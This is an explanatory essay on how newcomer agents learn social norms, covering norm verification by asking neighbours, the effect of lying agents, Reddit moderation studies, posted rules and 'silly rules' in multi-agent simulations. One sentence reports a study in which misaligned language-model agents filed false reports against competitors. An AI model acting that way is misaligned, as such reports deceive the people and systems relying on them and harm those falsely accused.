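The park agent asks a neighbour when the sanctions leave it with several candidate norms. In *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, Savarimuthu and colleagues call this step norm verification. The agent starts with the candidate that came before the largest share of sanctions and asks whether it is a norm of the society. It adopts the norm if the neighbour says yes, and after a yes or a no it asks about the next candidate, since the park may have more than one norm. If the neighbour doesn't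 know, the agent can ask somebody else or collect more observations. In the earlier example with ten sanctions, it would ask about eating, hear that eating is allowed, and then ask about littering.

The agent could instead ask for all the norms when it arrives. Savarimuthu and colleagues decided against this for two reasons. First, the answer might be a long list, mostly irrelevant to what the agent wants to do, whereas an agent that has watched for a while can ask a precise question. Second, members may lie, and an agent that already has some candidate norms is harder to mislead than one that has none. Savarimuthu and colleagues admit that this does not solve the problem, because a neighbour can lie about a candidate too.

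Precise questions also need little bandwidth. A yes or no answer is a single bit, even where the full set of norms would be too large to send to every arriving agent. Newcomers can use such questions to learn norms that members could not state. Few people could say, for example, how far apart strangers should stand, but most could tell a newcomer whether she is standing too close.

A missing shared vocabulary is harder to overcome. Divya could point at a dropped cup and ask whether that was all right, but she wouldn't know whether the answer was about the cup, the spot or the person who dropped it.

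Verification as Savarimuthu and colleagues designed it does not remove any of the three obstacles, because the agent asks only about acts it already suspects. It never asks about littering if nobody litters, if the shout comes too late, or if it doesn't recognise a turned back as a sanction. A newcomer who asked more freely could overcome all three obstacles. She could ask whether she may drop her cup before she does so, or ask a bystander why the woman on the bench turned away. She could also ask about compliant behaviour. If Divya asks why everyone walks round the lawn, she can find out whether they are following a norm or just avoiding mud.

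### How quickly answers spread

Savarimuthu and colleagues tested verification in a park with 100 agents. Fifty never littered, 46 littered, and 4 did not litter and punished those who did. In a sample run where agents could get confirmation only from a punisher, all of them had the norm by iteration 91. In a sample run where they could get it from any agent that had already accepted the norm, all of them had it by iteration 7.

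A rough calculation shows why the difference is so large. Suppose every agent without the norm asks one random agent per round. If only the four punishers can confirm the norm, each question has about a 4% chance of reaching one, and the expected number of uninformed agents falls below one after about 110 rounds. If every agent who has heard of the norm can pass it on, the number who know it grows from 4 to about 8, 15, 28, 49, 74 and 93 over the first six rounds, and almost everyone knows it after the seventh.

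However, the simulation measures how fast a belief spreads, not how accurately agents discover what a society already expects. At the start, only four agents objected to litter. A man who hates whistling could establish a norm against it in the same way, because everyone he convinced would confirm it to others. An agent that accepts one neighbour's confirmation can't tell an established norm from one person's rule that is spreading. It would learn more by asking several neighbours whether they themselves would object and how they learned of the norm.

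### Liars and members who don't know

Watching for sanctions before asking neighbours about a norm makes their answers more useful, even if some are false. Suppose neighbours tell the truth 90% of the time and otherwise say the opposite, so that a yes multiplies the odds of a norm by 9. If a candidate norm starts at odds of 1 to 1,000, a yes raises its probability only to about 1%. If Divya has already seen one sanction for the act, which multiplies the odds by 98, a yes raises the probability from about 9% to 47%, and a yes from a second neighbour raises it to 89%. The second answer raises it that much only if the two neighbours learned the norm independently. When anyone can confirm a norm, many of those who do will be repeating what the same punisher said.

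Savarimuthu, Arulanandam and Purvis (2011), in *Aspects of Active Norm Learning and the Effect of Lying*, tested how many liars a society of 100 agents can contain and still settle on driving on the left or the right. An agent gained a point when it met another that had chosen the same side and lost a point when the other had chosen differently. Agents learned by watching others and by asking which side was the norm, and in one test they also learned from their own encounters. The table shows the largest number of liars at which the convention always held.

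| How the agents learned, and when the test counted as passed | All agents agree | At least 80% agree |
|---|---|---|
| Watching and asking, checked once after 200 rounds | 25 | 29 |
| Watching and asking, agreement has to last | 2 | 11 |
| Watching, asking and own encounters, agreement has to last | 2 | 2 |

The single check made the society look much more robust than it was. In longer runs, honest agents believed a lie, lost points by driving on the wrong side, returned to the convention and then believed another lie. Also learning from their own encounters did not protect them. According to Savarimuthu and colleagues, it made agents settle on a convention faster but also abandon it faster.

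These agents were unusually gullible. When another agent recommended a side, they updated their estimates as if they had driven on that side themselves and gained a point, and they never learned who had lied to them. Agents that kept track of who had misled them could probably tolerate more liars. The convention tested also had no sanctions, so agents could not use a shout to check what they were told.

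Members may also have a motive to lie about who broke a norm. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, found that misaligned language-model agents filed false reports against their competitors. Such reports, and the sanctions that follow, could mislead a newcomer.

Honest members can be wrong as well. The regulars of a spotless park may sincerely warn Divya that people will shout at her, even though nobody would any more. Others may say no when they mean that they have never heard of the norm. At the start of the park simulation, 96 of the 100 agents did not know the norm, so an agent that treated ignorance as denial would nearly always have rejected the norm.

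### Testing a rule by breaking it

A newcomer who doesn't trust her neighbours can do what she suspects is forbidden and see how others respond. Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest this as an alternative to verification that would solve the problem of lying. It also solves the problem of rare violations, because the newcomer commits the violation herself. She knows what she did and when, and she can leave out the innocent acts that usually accompany the offence.

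Sometimes the most useful test is also the least harmful. If Divya can't tell whether bystanders were shouting about eating or littering, she can eat an apple and put the core in a bin. If nobody objects, littering is the more likely offence, and she has learned this without littering.

To test the littering norm itself, she would have to litter, possibly many times. With near-perfect enforcement, one act would be enough. If only one violation in ten draws a shout, she would have to litter 29 times without any reaction to reduce the odds that littering is forbidden to a twentieth of their starting value. Tests also fail if she doesn't recognise the response or leaves before it comes. *Aspects of Active Norm Learning* adds that an agent cannot try every possible action to see which ones draw a sanction. Its authors prefer that the agent treat a sanction for an accidental violation as a starting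 point, then check whether the same act draws sanctions again.

Savarimuthu and colleagues suggest that a software agent representing a person could also show its candidate norms to that person, who would decide which ones are norms. It could add, for example, that littering came before every sanction it saw and that half of all litterers were punished. This would avoid the violation, but the person may know no more about the society than the agent does.

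### Explaining sanctions to those who receive them

Reddit, a site of many separate discussion communities, provides field evidence on explained sanctions. Moderators remove posts that break a community's rules, but they don't always tell the poster. A removal without notice is an extreme case of an unrecognised sanction, and even people who notice it may not know what they did wrong.

Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after one of their posts was removed. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. Users who had read the community's guidelines or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to be willing to post again. This difference in attitude does not show that they had learned the norm.

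*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) comes closer to measuring learning because it links explanations to users' later submissions and removals, using a sample of 32 million Reddit posts. Users who received explanations tended to behave better in that community afterwards. However, moderators did not assign explanations at random and may have given them more often to people who seemed willing to learn. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) also cites a study by Tyler and colleagues in which users who received education about the rules in the week after a removal were less likely to break them again.

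For a newcomer who learns by watching, it matters more whether explanations also teach onlookers. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha examined this using 85.5 million posts from 13 months in two large communities, r/AskReddit and r/science. They identified 636 public explanations that moderators posted in June 2022 and compared people who had commented in the same discussions with similar people who had not. They excluded people whose posts had been removed.

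In the following months, the onlookers posted more and interacted with others more than the comparison group did, but the quality of their posts did not improve significantly. Explanations may therefore encourage onlookers to take part without teaching them much about the norms. The result is hard to interpret because the researchers could not see who had read an explanation. They treated commenting in the discussion as a sign of having read it, but some commenters may have left before the moderator explained anything. Many onlookers may also have already known the rules and had little to learn.

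Other evidence suggests that onlookers do learn from sanctions. Jhaver, Rathi and Saha cite work by Seering and colleagues on the live-streaming site Twitch, which found that banning a type of behaviour made it less frequent in other people's later messages. Effects may depend on who gives the explanation and how. *Who, Why, and How* notes that most research has treated moderation as uniform. It examines 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit to separate the effects of the moderator, the violation and the wording.

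An explanation that reaches newcomers lets them learn from a sanction that is delayed or that they wouldn't otherwise recognise, since it identifies the response as a sanction and names the act that prompted it. It doesn't help where violations are rare, because moderators have nothing to explain until somebody breaks a rule.

### Showing newcomers the rules

Posted rules work even if nobody has broken them yet. Matias (2019), in *Preventing Online Harassment and Increasing Group Participation*, tested them in a randomised experiment on r/science. For about a month in 2016, some discussions opened with a message that welcomed readers and listed what moderators would remove, including jokes, abusive comments and medical advice. The message also gave the number of moderators, 1,200, so newcomers could learn about enforcement as well as the rules.

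Without the message, a first-time commenter had a 52.5% chance of complying, according to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*. The message raised this by just over 8 percentage points and increased newcomers' participation by 70% on average. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than the studies of removal explanations, but the increase in compliance doesn't measure learning alone because, as Matias notes, the message also influenced who chose to join. Some people who wanted to tell jokes may have stayed away, and some careful people may have commented because they now knew what was allowed.

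About 39% of first-time commenters still broke a rule in discussions with the message. If both averages applied to a discussion that would otherwise have attracted 100 newcomers, the message would raise that number to 170. About 66 of them would break a rule, compared with about 48 without the message. So moderators could have more violations to deal with even though a larger share of newcomers complied.

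A reminder may do little when people already know the norm. In an experiment with 4,081 participants, Celadin, Panizza and Capraro (*Promoting civil discourse on social media using nudges*, 2024) showed people one of seven messages as they entered a simulated newsfeed. None of the messages, including those that drew attention to what other people do or approve of, significantly changed how much people engaged with harmful content. Most people presumably know that others disapprove of hate speech, but a newcomer to r/science might not know that moderators delete jokes. This is only one possible explanation for the different results, because the two experiments also measured different behaviour.

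Stating the norm helps language models much more than it helped these newcomers. Li and colleagues found that it more than doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success, to 90.7%. Posting a rule removes all three obstacles if somebody can write it down accurately. Newcomers still need some other way to learn the implicit norms and to find out which written rules people no longer enforce.

### Silly rules and the state of enforcement

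A society could also give newcomers more sanctions to watch by keeping rules whose violation does no direct harm. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls these silly rules. A dress code is a silly rule because breaking it leaves nobody else materially worse off, whereas a speed limit is an important rule because other people are safer when a driver obeys it.

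Silly rules can matter a great deal to the people who follow them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of the Awá, who are hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend at least four hours a day making and repairing arrows. In one season they carried 402 arrows on nine trips and used nine of them. The men use only dark feathers, although bright ones would presumably fly as well. One man makes unusually long arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. An observer who cared only about how well an arrow works would ignore feather colour and so break a norm.

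To study what such rules do for a group, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a model in which some members are punishers and the rest never punish. Each round has five steps:

1. Every member decides whether to stay or to leave for good with a payoff of zero.
2. The model pairs the remaining members at random and draws a silly or an important rule for each pair.
3. Punishers pay a small cost, $c$, to signal that they will punish violations.
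4. One member of the pair becomes the potential victim and the other the bystander. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander is a punisher and breaks it otherwise.
5. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys and loses 1 when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing.

Leaving aside the cost of signalling, membership is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers. Nobody knows the true share, so members estimate it from the bystanders they encounter. A member who starts with the equivalent of $\alpha$ punishers and $\beta$ non-punishers in memory, and adds each new bystander to the count, estimates the share as

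$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Silly rules let a member observe more bystanders without risking anything. In the model, interactions involving silly rules are added to the important ones and do not replace them. If 90% of interactions involve silly rules, a member sees ten bystanders for every important interaction, instead of one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when signalling is free, uncertainty about the share of punishers does almost no harm once nearly all the rules are silly. If $d$ is the share of interactions that involve silly rules, a member can take part in $1/\sqrt{1-d}$ interactions and then decide whether to stay. At $d = 0.99$ that is 10 interactions, of which 0.1 on average are important. At $d = 0.9999$ it is 100 interactions, of which 0.01 on average are important. As $d$ approaches 1, her estimate of the share of punishers becomes as accurate as she likes,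 while the average number of important interactions she risks before deciding approaches zero.

### When silly rules help a group and when they destroy it

The simulations used groups of 100 agents, with 1,000 groups for each setting in the first test. They varied the share of silly rules, the cost of signalling, the true share of punishers and how confident the agents were at the start.

| Situation | Punishers | Starting memory (punishers : non-punishers) | Groups with many silly rules |
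|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and confident | 60% | 30 : 20 | shrank and collapsed more often as signalling became more costly |
| Confidence shaken without cause | 60% | 1.2 : 0.8 | survived more often, if signalling was cheap |
| Too few punishers | 40% | 1.2 : 0.8 | collapsed sooner, if signalling was cheap |

In the first two situations, agents start with the correct estimate of 60%. After meeting one non-punisher, a confident agent lowers its estimate only to 59%, but an agent with shaken confidence lowers it to 40% and may leave a group worth staying in. If the group has many silly rules, the shaken agent soon meets enough punishers to correct its estimate. When 90% of interactions involved silly rules, about three quarters of the groups still existed after 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilising, if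 they survived at all.

The faster collapse in the last row is an advantage, because with only 40% punishers, members lose by staying, and silly rules help them discover this sooner.

In a stable group, members already know that enforcement works, so they learn little from silly rules, which still carry a signalling cost. When that cost was 0.02, groups with many silly rules collapsed rapidly, while those with the fewest kept their size. This is probably because punishers lose by staying, and once they leave, nobody protects the other members. If 90% of interactions involve silly rules, a punisher who signals every time loses 0.2 for each important interaction. In a group with 60% punishers, a victim expects to gain 0.2 from an important interaction, but a member is the victim only half the time, so the average gain is 0.1. Without silly rules, a punisher would lose only 0.02 for the same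 gain.

### What silly rules can teach a newcomer

Unlike a newcomer such as Divya, the agents in this model start with perfect knowledge of which actions break the rules, and they learn only how many members punish. The model therefore shows how silly rules help people find out whether a group enforces its norms, but not how they could learn what those norms are. It also assumes that everybody recognises a punisher's signal.

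Knowing how often people enforce norms would still help Divya interpret silence. Suppose she learns from a sign that the park bans hats at the fountain, then sees visitors break the rule 50 times and hears bystanders object 5 times. If the same bystanders enforce a norm against littering one time in ten, seeing ten ignored acts of littering should reduce her odds that the norm exists only to about a third of what they were. The objections to hats also show her how people in this park object, so she may recognise a tongue click as an objection when somebody litters.

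This inference depends on people enforcing minor and serious norms at similar rates. They do in the model, because each bystander punishes either every violation or none, but they may not in daily life. Dutch participants in Molho and colleagues' study were less likely to confront offenders over acts they thought more seriously wrong. A newcomer who judged enforcement by how people treat violations of the hat rule could therefore expect them to shout at serious offenders when they would gossip about them instead.

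Silly rules also give newcomers more to learn, and frequent sanctions about hats could keep the park agent from noticing the littering norm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI system that doesn't distinguish silly rules from important ones could make other mistakes. It might expect speed limits to vary between societies as freely as dress codes do, although important rules usually vary for a reason. When it can't follow every rule, it might also compromise equally on all of them instead of giving up the silly ones first.

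### A pointless taboo that helped agents learn

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, studied groups of eight reinforcement-learning agents that had to learn how to punish and which acts to avoid. The agents collected berries of 24 colours, one of which was poisonous. The poison took effect only 100 steps later, when it reduced the value of each further berry from 4 points to 1. By then, an agent had eaten many berries and could hardly tell which one had made it ill.

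The researchers compared three sets of rules: one with no taboos, one with a taboo against the poisonous berry, and one with taboos against both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. An agent that ate a forbidden berry changed colour as seen by the other agents. Any agent that punished it gained 15 points overall, while the offender lost 35. An agent that punished an innocent one lost 20 points, and its target lost 35.

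Agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry without a taboo against eating it. When there was a taboo, they first became better at punishing offenders and then began to avoid the berry. The taboo made learning easier because punishment came much sooner than the harm from the poison, and no agent had to understand the poison.

Adding the pointless taboo helped further. With twice as many berries to avoid, agents at first ate more forbidden berries and received more punishments. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries than agents with only the useful taboo, and they avoided the poison better throughout. Köster and colleagues attribute this to the extra practice in punishing. Some groups with only the useful taboo also relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but no groups with both taboos did.

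The group's total rewards were clearly higher with the pointless taboo in the third and fourth tenths of training, but the advantage did not last, possibly because enforcing a useless rule uses up points. It tended to be larger when there were more agents, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, though not consistently.

These agents had to discover which berries led to punishment, so they learned more about the content of the rules than the agents in the earlier model did. But the environment marked every offender and rewarded whoever punished them, so no agent had to infer from a sanction that somebody had broken a norm. All the agents also learned together from the beginning. A newcomer joining a trained group would see few violations of either taboo, because the others would already have learned to avoid both berries. A minor rule keeps producing sanctions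 for newcomers to watch only if people continue to break it.
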